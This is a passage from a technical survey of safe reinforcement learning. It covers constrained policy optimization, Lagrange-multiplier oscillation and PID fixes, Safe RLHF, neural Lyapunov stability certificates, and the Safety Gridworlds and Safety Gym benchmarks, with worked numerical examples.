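Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = ½, so a step can be at most 1 long. Let g = (1, 1) and b = (0, 1), so increasing either parameter raises the reward, but only increasing the second raises the cost. If the policy is 0.6 below its cost limit, the best step is (0.8, 0.6), which uses up the whole margin. If it is 0.6 above the limit, the best step is (0.8, −0.6), which removes the excess and still improves the reward a little. The multiplier λ is 0.25 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, whereas Borkar's method adjusts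 it gradually.

If the policy is 1.5 above the limit, no step of length 1 can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

Here that is (0, −1), which leaves the policy still 0.5 above the limit. Because these calculations are approximate, the program also shortens a proposed step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints.

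### How much the bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues proved that if an update solves the problem exactly, before the simplification, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over a run. The other arises because slightly different actions lead to different states, where the policies may differ again.

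With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound, including one that is unsafe at every step.

Achiam and colleagues' experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the extra term about 5,600ε, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. Keeping the extra term below even 1 would require ε below 0.0002. Smaller steps would tighten the bound, and ε also shrinks as the policies become more similar. Achiam and colleagues had derived an update that never breaks the limit, given exact quantities and a safe starting policy, but they expected its steps to be too small when γ is close to 1. The case for CPO as used in practice therefore depends on experiments.

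In one of the two simulated tasks, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples while avoiding bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and then held it there. A comparison method that used the same trust region but adjusted its multiplier gradually usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it along the way. With this method, for example, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run at around update 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier.

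Fixed penalties did worse than CPO. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have to find the right penalty by trial and error, which CPO avoids. Most of the CPO runs also added a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost, to allow for approximation errors. But all these results concern the average cost in a simulator, and a policy that exactly meets a limit of 10 still spends time in the unsafe zone.

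Achiam and colleagues cite Altman's book and Chow and colleagues, but neither Borkar's constrained actor-critic algorithm nor Bhatnagar's extension of it.

### Why multipliers oscillate

CPO is complicated to implement, and in a 2019 comparison on the Safety Gym benchmark, plain Lagrangian methods did as well or better. Those methods still had the problem seen with the ant. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained it with control theory. Achiam and Abbeel had also co-written the CPO paper.

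The usual update adds a multiple of C − d to the multiplier, so the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control and know that it tends to oscillate. A simple model shows why. Let y be the excess cost C − d, and suppose that it falls when λ is above its correct value λ* and rises when λ is below it:

ẏ = −a(λ − λ*) and λ̇ = Ky.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives ÿ = −aKy, the equation of a frictionless spring. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle repeats. With a = 1 and K = 0.01, one cycle takes about 63 updates.

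If the multiplier also includes a term K_P y, which responds to the current excess, the equation becomes

ÿ + aK_P ẏ + aKy = 0.

The new middle term acts like friction. In this example, K_P = 0.2 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

Stooke and colleagues used a full proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most common designs in control engineering. Its derivative term responds to a rise in cost since the last update, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. On simulated robots, the proportional term damped the oscillations and the derivative term prevented overshoot. A much faster integral term also stopped the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

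The right settings still depend on the units of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the correct λ by 10. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning then looked almost the same when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, let the strength of the correction depend on how sensitive the cost is to the policy. If a policy is 4 units over the limit and the cost gradient has length 2, the shortest step back has a length of about 4/2 = 2. If the gradient has length 8, a step of 0.5 is enough, and a larger one would overshoot. With g now standing for the excess cost, CSPO replaces λ by

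λ + αg / ‖∇g‖²

whenever g is positive, where α sets the strength of the correction. This is in effect a proportional term with an automatic gain. It vanishes once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies satisfy the conditions for an optimum. On navigation and locomotion benchmarks, CSPO returned to safety faster than competing methods and earned more reward within the limit. The convergence guarantee is weak, since the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶ and an answer ten times as precise may take a million times as many.

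Hao and colleagues handle conflicts between reward and risk without a multiplier. If the update that raises reward would also raise risk, their method removes from the reward-raising and risk-lowering directions the part of each that opposes the other, then combines what remains.

### The duality gap for neural networks

Lagrangian methods rely on the duality gap being zero, as it is for finite MDPs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extended this result to continuous states and actions. The gap is zero even though the expected return is not a concave function of the policy, because mixing the occupation measures of two policies gives another achievable occupation measure.

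The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit. It also assumes that the learner can choose any policy, but no network can represent them all. With a network, the gap is at best close to zero, and only if the network can closely approximate any policy.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always make the problem solvable. To evaluate a multiplier exactly, the learner must find the best policy for it, but gradient methods may stop at a local optimum. Even with a zero gap, the right multiplier may not determine the correct policy, as in the ledge example.

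### Correcting one action at a time

An average limit was unsuitable for the cooling of a data centre, where temperatures must never exceed a threshold. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, therefore added a safety layer after the policy network. It predicts each safety signal, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)ᵀa,

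where a small neural network computes the vector g(s) from the state. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back:

a* = a − g · max(0, excess) / (gᵀg).

Suppose a room is at 28 degrees with a limit of 30, and the policy sets two heaters to (1, 1). If g = (2, 1), the predicted temperature is 31, one degree too high. Since gᵀg = 5, the layer subtracts g/5 = (0.4, 0.2). The heaters then run at (0.6, 0.8), and the predicted temperature is 30.

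This formula is correct if at most one limit matters at a time, the signal depends roughly linearly on the action, and one step is enough to avoid danger. A moving object breaks the last condition, so the designer has to add a margin. The cart on its track can brake at 1 meter per second squared, so a margin of 5 centimeters is enough only at speeds below about 0.32 meters per second.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, all in confined spaces. With the layer, the agent broke no limits in any of the ten training runs on each task. When they instead penalized the agent for getting near the walls, violations still occurred at all six distances they tried. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the layer, because without the layer most attempts ended at a wall before the spaceship earned any reward.

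The layer first had to learn from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant, a conservative backup controller would take over before the system reached its true limit. Simplex works this way, though they do not cite it. They also found that data from actions that changed at every step gave less accurate predictions but a safer layer than data from episodes with one constant action.

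### Returning to the tail

By 2022, researchers had evidence that individual runs can exceed a limit even when the average cost stays within it. *Saute RL* (2022) adds a running cost budget to the state and aims to keep almost every run within that budget. The paper reports costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards.

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task score |
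|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Saute RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The three methods that limit the average reduced the mean cost somewhat, but the tail of their cost distribution was much the same as with no constraint. The PID controller did not significantly improve on the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, but the pattern is what one would expect, since a limit on the average does not separately penalize the worst runs.

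*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) penalizes only the part of the cost that exceeds a budget. The robot whose runs cost 0, 10 or 100 has an average cost of 2.8, so it meets an average limit of 10. But its expected excess over 10 is 0.02 × 90 = 1.8, and a rule that keeps this excess near zero would reject the policy. The CVaR formula contains the same kind of excess term. The method also includes the cost so far in the state and divides by γ at each step, much as Chow and colleagues did.

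Because the budget is an input to the policy, the owner can change it without retraining, as long as it stays in the range used in training. In a test with a simulated car, a version that limited only the average cost kept that average just below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than double. Penalizing the excess nearly eliminated these overruns and reduced the reward only slightly. Across 16 navigation tasks, the method beat all its competitors by a wide margin.

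CPO itself is still in use as a starting point. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same trust region and local approximations.

### Language models

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied the constrained formulation to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the chatbot to score well. With a single score, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in each comparison. Dai and colleagues instead collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm and trained two models, one that scores helpfulness and one that gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They then trained the chatbot to maximize expected helpfulness while keeping expected cost below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier that rises when answers become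 too harmful.

They applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model from that year. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent, and evaluators also rated the answers as more helpful. Alpaca-7B was a weak model with little prior safety training, so these results provide little evidence of how much the method would improve a current model.

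Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be harmless, then relaxed this to a limit on the average cost, which was easier to optimize. Under such a limit, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 percent of answers have a cost of −5 and 10 percent have a cost of 20, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

Another weakness is that the learner only estimates the average cost from a sample. Chittepu and colleagues, including Philip Thomas, addressed this in 2025 by applying Thomas's approach for safe policy improvement to language models. Their method trains the model under a cost limit stricter than the real one, then tests it on separate data and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on the expected cost is within the real limit. This controls the risk of approving a model whose average cost is too high, but the test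 still concerns the average, and it depends on how well the learned cost model detects harm.

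## Neural Lyapunov functions and their verification, from 2017

A neural network that meets a limit on average cost in a simulator may still crash a drone. A Lyapunov function can rule this out for a region of starting states, because it decreases along every trajectory from that region. Perkins and Barto had to supply such functions by hand. In 2017 researchers showed how a learner could test one against uncertain data, and soon afterwards they were training neural networks as Lyapunov functions.

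### Testing for a decrease on a grid

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause start from a model that is only partly right and use a Gaussian process to learn its errors from measurements. The designer supplies a Lyapunov function V and a starting policy that brings the system to its target from a small region around that target.

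The learner has to show that V decreases at every state in a larger level set, meaning all states where V is at most c. It knows the next state only to within an error bar, and it can check only finitely many states. Lipschitz constants, which bound how much a function can change per unit of distance, cover both gaps. Let μ(x) be the predicted next state, e(x) its error bar and L_V the Lipschitz constant of V. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, it is enough that each grid point in the level set satisfies

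V(μ(x)) + L_V e(x) < V(x) − L_Δ τ,

where L_Δ bounds how quickly the one-step change in V can vary between neighbouring states. If the error bars are right, the whole level set then belongs to the region of attraction.

In a simple example, the system is x′ = x + u, the policy is u = −x/2 and V = |x|. The paper's formula gives L_Δ = 2.5, so a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a margin of 0.025. The model correctly predicts that the next state is x/2, with an error bar of ±0.3 at x = 1 and ±1.2 at x = 2, where there are no data yet. At x = 1, the next value of V is at most 0.8, which is below 0.975, so the point passes. At x = 2, it could be 2.2, so the point fails. If nearby measurements reduce the error bar there to ±0.5, the bound drops to 1.5 and the point passes. Very close to the target, V has almost no room to decrease and the test cannot pass, so the method relies on the starting policy there.

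To collect data, the learner considers only states in the certified region and actions that are sure to keep the next state inside it. It tries the state-action pair whose outcome is most uncertain, much as SafeOpt does with settings, and uses the current policy as a backup. It then updates the model, improves the policy and repeats the grid test. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an idealized version never leaves the true region of attraction and eventually explores everything it can safely certify with the given V, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the learner can reach any state in the certified region.

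"Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees" (2017) reports a test of a practical version of the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the initial model of the pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the region in which recovery was certified had grown but still lay inside the true region of recovery, and the pendulum had never fallen.

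For V they used the learner's estimate of future cost. Without discounting, each step lowers the future cost by the amount just incurred, so a value function can serve as a Lyapunov function. With discounting, the value function can fail to decrease, but the grid test would detect this. The practical version used error bars of two standard deviations, so the guarantee holds for each state separately, not for all states together.

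### Fitting the shape of the safe region

As in Simplex, the ellipsoids of a quadratic V can leave out many safe states. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained a neural network V so that its level sets would match the shape of the safe region under a fixed controller. They set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where each layer of the network φ outputs zero if and only if its input is zero. This makes V zero at the target and positive everywhere else for any weights, so only the decrease of V along trajectories has to be checked.

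They treated training as a classification problem. A state gets the label y = 1 if it belongs to the region of attraction and y = −1 if not, and V should be below 1 for safe states and above 1 for the rest. The loss for a state x with next state x′ is

max(0, −y(1 − V(x))) + λ ((y + 1)/2) max(0, V(x′) − V(x)).

The first term penalizes states on the wrong side of the boundary. The second penalizes any increase in V, but only at safe states.

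Since the true region is not known in advance, the program begins with a small certified level set. It simulates states just outside this set and labels them safe if they end up inside. It then retrains the network and repeats the grid test. On a simulated pendulum, the certified set grew to cover most of the true region, more than could be certified with a quadratic function or a sum-of-squares polynomial (one that can be written as a sum of squares, so it is never negative). The polynomial did badly because the sum-of-squares method could not account for the motor's torque limit.

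Richards and colleagues warn that the certified set can also shrink between rounds. The trial runs are another difficulty because they start outside the certified set, which is harmless in simulation but might make a real pendulum fall.

### A learner and a solver

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, work first presented in 2019, replaced the grid with a solver that searches for counterexamples. They also trained the controller together with V. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, is

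average of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) ] + V(0)²,

where the average is over sampled states and V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the system's motion. A loss of zero means that no sampled state breaks the Lyapunov conditions, but there may be violations between the samples.

The solver, dReal, therefore looks for any state with |x|² ≥ ε where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and resumes training. The process ends when dReal finds none. dReal never misses a real violation. Because of rounding, it sometimes returns a state that is not a violation, but this only adds a training example.

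The cart from the Simplex example shows one round. Its position p and velocity v follow ṗ = v and v̇ = −p − v, ignoring the motor's limit. Let the candidate be V = p² + apv + v², with a single number a to learn. Then

V̇ = −(ap² + apv + (2 − a)v²).

Suppose a = −0.5 and the only sample so far is p = 0, v = 1. There V = 1 and V̇ = −2.5, so the loss is zero. The solver returns p = 1, v = 0, where V is increasing because V̇ = 0.5. With this state added, the average loss is 0.25, and it falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in a. A gradient step with step size 2 raises a to 0.5. Now V̇ = −(0.5p² + 0.5pv + 1.5v²), which is negative everywhere except at the target, so the solver finds no more violations and the proof is complete. Any a between 0 and 1.6 would have worked.

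For an inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues found a Lyapunov function that was valid within a distance of 6 from the target. The sum-of-squares method certified only an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller, only one with diameters of 6 and 0.1. Across their examples, the region of attraction was 300 to 600 percent larger than LQR's.

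The solver ignores a small ball around the target, with a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum, so its check proves that the system gets close to the target but doesn't cover its behavior inside the ball. For a six-state ducted fan and a two-link arm, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical trouble in dReal. The arm also took about 250 times as long as the pendulum. Researchers who later reran the method reported errors and reproducibility problems beyond two dimensions.

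### Mixed-integer programs

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, chose networks that are easier to verify exactly. Each neuron in their networks multiplies its input by 1 if it is positive and by a smaller constant if it is negative. A network of such neurons is linear in pieces, so one yes-or-no variable per neuron is enough to describe which piece applies. They used networks for the controller, for part of V and for the dynamics. A mixed-integer program, which optimizes over both continuous and yes-or-no variables, can then find the state in a box where

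V(x′) − V(x) + κV(x)

is largest, for a small κ > 0. A maximum of zero proves that V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at every step. Otherwise the solver returns the worst counterexample. In the worst case the work doubles with each extra neuron, though solvers can usually rule out most combinations early.

Solving the larger training problem for a planar quadrotor with six states took a day. In 10,000 simulations with the original equations of motion, the neural controller reached the target 9,996 times and an LQR controller 8,078 times. The LQR controller often failed because it called for more thrust than the motors could produce.

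Training for a three-dimensional quadrotor, which has 12 states, took three days. Dai and colleagues tried two ways of using counterexamples. Adding them to the training data was fast for the pendulum but timed out after five days on the quadrotor, probably because the networks fitted the collected states and violated the Lyapunov conditions elsewhere. Reducing the worst violation directly took about 66 hours on average in a smaller test region.

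The certificate for the 12-state quadrotor applied to a neural approximation of its dynamics, which had to be fairly crude to keep the mixed-integer program manageable. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations, the Lyapunov function V sometimes increased. The quadrotor still reached its target in every simulation, but the proof does not establish convergence under those equations.

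### Bound propagation

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used a verifier called α,β-CROWN. For a box of states, it propagates upper and lower bounds through each operation in the network and the dynamics. If the resulting bound proves the Lyapunov condition, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and checks the pieces.

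The crudest bounds are intervals. Suppose x′ = 0.7x and V = |x|, and the verifier has to show that x − 0.7x is positive for x between 0.5 and 1. Since x is at least 0.5 and 0.7x is at most 0.7, the lower bound is −0.2, which is too low to prove the claim. Splitting the interval at 0.75 gives a bound of 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05 for the upper half, which is enough, but 0.5 − 0.525 = −0.025 for the lower half. Splitting the lower half at 0.625 gives bounds of 0.0625 and 0.1, which completes the proof. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN account for how both terms depend on x and would prove this example without splitting. Larger problems still need many splits, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel.

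Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box, then certified the largest level set inside it. The new condition requires V to decrease and the next state to remain in the box, but only from states where V is below a threshold ρ. In their example, x′ = 0.9x in each of two dimensions and V is the squared distance from the target. Every state in the square from −1 to 1 is safe, but the older method certifies only the largest circle inside it. The share it leaves out grows with the number of dimensions, as with the Simplex ellipsoids.

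During training they searched for counterexamples with gradient steps, which take little compute, and ran the full verifier only afterwards. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor that could observe its whole state. It took 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that had to estimate its state from six lidar distances. That problem had eight dimensions, because V also had to cover the estimation error. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) later moved the splitting of boxes into training.

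A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier's code. Yang and colleagues found that the mixed-integer programming implementation for *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) had left parts of the region unchecked for a six-state aircraft. The corrected version failed on that aircraft.

### How far verification had got by 2026

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) looks for stability certificates for policies trained by reinforcement learning, with a planar quadrotor as its largest example. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds wind to a similar quadrotor. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) prove a related property called contraction, in which any two trajectories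 approach each other under a learned measure of distance. They trained a controller for a ten-state quadrotor and verified a ten-dimensional region in under ten minutes, excluding compile time.

| Work | Largest system | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Ducted fan, 6 states | Conditions slightly relaxed |
| Dai and colleagues | Quadrotor, 12 states | Proof covers a neural approximation of the dynamics |
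| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar, 8 dimensions | No disturbances |
| *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* | Planar quadrotor, 6 states | Controller has two layers of eight neurons |
| *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* | Planar quadrotor, 6 states | Very weak wind |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor, 10 states | Contraction instead of a Lyapunov function |

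The number of states alone is a poor measure of progress, since the 12-state result is the oldest of the larger ones and has the weakest link to the real machine. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) address that weakness for continuous-time systems with a program that lists the regions where a piecewise-linear V is linear and checks each one against the exact smooth dynamics. They also proved that verifying such functions is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

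Verifying Lyapunov stability has also become a shared test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes this problem for a planar quadrotor but replaces the real equations with a small network, as Dai and colleagues did.

### A Lyapunov function for a cost budget

In 2018, Chow and colleagues used the term "Lyapunov function" for a function L that bounds the expected cost still to come in a constrained MDP. Unlike a Lyapunov function used to prove stability, L does not require the system to settle anywhere. They credit Perkins and Barto with bringing Lyapunov functions into reinforcement learning.

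Their method needs a baseline policy that already keeps the expected total cost within a limit d₀. If d(x) is the cost of the current step and x₀ the starting state, L must satisfy

L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)] in every state, and L(x₀) ≤ d₀,

where the expectation is under the baseline policy and L is zero once the run ends. L works like a budget for the rest of the run. The learner may adopt any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state. Applying the inequality repeatedly from x₀ shows that the new policy's expected total cost is at most L(x₀), and so at most d₀. A limit on the whole run thus becomes a separate linear condition on the action probabilities in each state.

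The baseline's own expected cost would be a valid L, but it would allow little improvement over the baseline. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance to the cost of each step when they compute L. In the simplest version, the allowance is the unused part of the budget divided by the expected number of steps.

Suppose the robot makes two crossings, survives any fall, and may fall at most 0.02 times in expectation. The baseline always takes the detour and never falls, so the allowance is 0.01 per crossing. L is then 0.02 before the first crossing and 0.01 before the second. If the robot takes the first ledge with probability q, the condition is 0.02q + 0.01 ≤ 0.02, so q can be at most 0.5. The same limit applies to the second crossing. If the first ledge offered a much larger reward, the best plan would be to take it every time and then use the detour. That plan meets the overall limit,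 but the equal allowance forbids it.

Chow and colleagues proved that a suitable Lyapunov function permits an optimal policy if the baseline policy is close enough to optimal. This closeness is hard to check without already knowing the optimal policy.

The main advantage is that, if the calculations are exact, every policy during training meets the cost limit. A gradually adjusted Lagrange multiplier does not ensure this. CPO had the same aim, but Chow and colleagues' approach also works with value-based methods such as Q-learning. In large problems, however, the learner has to estimate L, and an error in the estimate can lead it to accept a policy that breaks the limit.

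### How much the designer must know

A fair criticism of proofs of physical stability is that they require knowledge a learner often lacks. Chang, Dai, Yang and their colleagues all had equations for their systems. With such equations, the learning can take place in simulation, as Perkins and Barto had conceded about their own examples.

The equations do not have to be accurate, since the initial model of the 2017 pendulum had the wrong mass and no friction. But the learner still needed valid error bars, Lipschitz constants and a safe starting policy. Hashimoto and colleagues compare several other approaches and list what each needs in advance, such as a recovery policy, part of a model or a small region already known to be safe.

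Methods for systems with disturbances still handle only small ones. In the 2026 quadrotor example, wind can accelerate the craft by at most 0.003 meters per second squared, about 0.03 percent of gravitational acceleration. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) allows random disturbances and proves a bound on the probability of reaching the target, but its method is still difficult to apply to high-dimensional systems.

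### Why more dimensions are hard

The number of points in the grid test grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the size of a shield's finite model. Solvers and bound propagation avoid a fixed grid, but they may still have to split the state space into a very large number of pieces.

Training also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. If the region of attraction spans half the training box in each direction, it can fill at most a quarter of the box in two dimensions and a thousandth in ten, where random samples almost always miss it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) steers samples towards the region and enlarges the box as the region grows.

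The ten-state quadrotor is the best evidence that these difficulties do not rule out verification, although its method checks 2ⁿ corners for n dimensions, which is 1,024 for ten states but over a million for twenty. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) also learned a Lyapunov function for a ten-dimensional system but could test it only numerically, and reports that certificates of this size remain challenging for dReal and α,β-CROWN. *SCORE* (2026) uses extreme value theory to certify regions of attraction statistically rather than by formal proof.

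### Stability without safety

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a stable system can still pass through dangerous states. In the cart example, suppose the cart starts 0.9 meters from its target and is moving away at 0.9 meters per second. V decreases the whole time, but the cart travels out to 1.15 meters, past the end of its 1-meter track.

The usual remedy is to certify only level sets that contain no forbidden states. With a = 0.5, the largest level set within the cart's limits on position and speed is V ≤ 0.94. The dangerous start has V = 2.03, so the certificate would not cover it. This works well for a track with two ends. An obstacle near the target is harder, since the level set has to contain the target and leave out the obstacle.

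Some researchers have therefore constrained the path itself. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, kept a simulated cart-pole within its limits with high probability while it learned. *Closing the Loop* (2026) is about verifying that a neural controller reaches a goal or avoids a forbidden region within a fixed time. One of its test problems is a 12-state quadrotor that must settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06. Such a proof does not cover what happens after that time, but it can also apply to a task with no resting point, such as running.

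## Benchmarks for deep safe reinforcement learning, from 2017

Researchers who verified neural controllers tested them on pendulums and quadrotors, those who built shields used mazes and water tanks, and Achiam and colleagues designed their own tasks for CPO, so the results were hard to compare. Researchers concerned about the long-term safety of AI created the first shared tests. Deep safe reinforcement learning researchers soon measured progress by how much reward an agent earned on such tests while keeping its average cost below a fixed limit.

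### From a proposal to gridworlds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a suite of toy environments in which a careless learner would come to harm, but a careful one could predict the dangers. Very little prior knowledge can be enough to predict danger, as when someone who wants to learn about tigers recognizes that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already tested safe exploration to some extent, but a learner might overfit to the particular catastrophes in these tests and learn nothing about avoiding others. The suite therefore had to include many different kinds of danger.

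*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a first suite of environments, built at DeepMind. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and together they illustrate eight safety problems, such as side effects and learners that behave well only under supervision. The island navigation environment tests safe exploration. A robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to reach a goal, and the run ends if it enters the water. The robot observes its distance from the nearest water at every step, and a safe learner would keep this distance above zero from the start of training.

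Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither had a way to treat its distance from the water as a constraint. In another environment, a bridge across a lava lake moved by one cell between training and testing. Agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each step. Both averaged below −70 in the test, and in some runs they went straight into the lava.

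Researchers still use these worlds. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a learner that observed its distance from the water explored the island efficiently and found the best policy. Without this information, the same learner overestimated the risk of every state. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the worlds to language models as text. In one failed run, the model's stated plan was to go around the lava, but it miscounted its column and moved into it, which is better evidence that it had trouble reading the text grid than that it was reckless.

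Leike and colleagues hoped that later suites would have three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics. They also warned that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced a benchmark suite with simulated physics, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Achiam was first author on the CPO paper.

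In Safety Gym, a robot moves through a cluttered area. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places.

The dangers include marked areas on the ground ("hazards"), fragile objects ("vases"), fixed pillars and moving obstacles ("gremlins"). Pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Each combination of robot and task has a version without dangers, for debugging, and two constrained versions of different difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments in total. The program rearranges the layout at random before every run, so a learner cannot succeed by memorizing one path.

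At each step the program returns a reward and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues limited the average cost to 25 per 1,000-step run, so a policy can meet the limit while being unsafe in 2.5 percent of steps.

*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, uses the example of a self-driving car to illustrate setting a limit on collisions instead of a fixed penalty for each one. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets that rate.

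Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the average return of the final policy, its average cost, and

cost rate = (total cost during training) / (number of training steps).

A cost rate of 0.025 means that runs during training met the limit of 25 on average. This measure includes mistakes made while learning, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A learner that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a dangerous start can have little effect on the rate if training is long.

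To combine results from different tasks, they divided each result by that of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular relative of TRPO, trained without constraints. For the final cost, they used only the excess over the limit. If the limit is 25 and PPO has an average cost of 75 while another method has 35, the excesses are 50 and 10, so the second method's violation is 0.2. The table shows averages over the 18 environments.

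| Method | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess cost, while CPO's excess cost was still 59 percent of PPO's. OpenAI described this result as "overturning a previous result in the field", because in 2017 CPO had kept to its limits better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's excess cost to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones.

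Achiam co-wrote both papers, which makes the unfavorable result for CPO more credible. However, the comparison left out the learned failure predictor that most of the original CPO runs had used. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand, trained each method only three times per task, and cautioned that the results might not show any method at its best.

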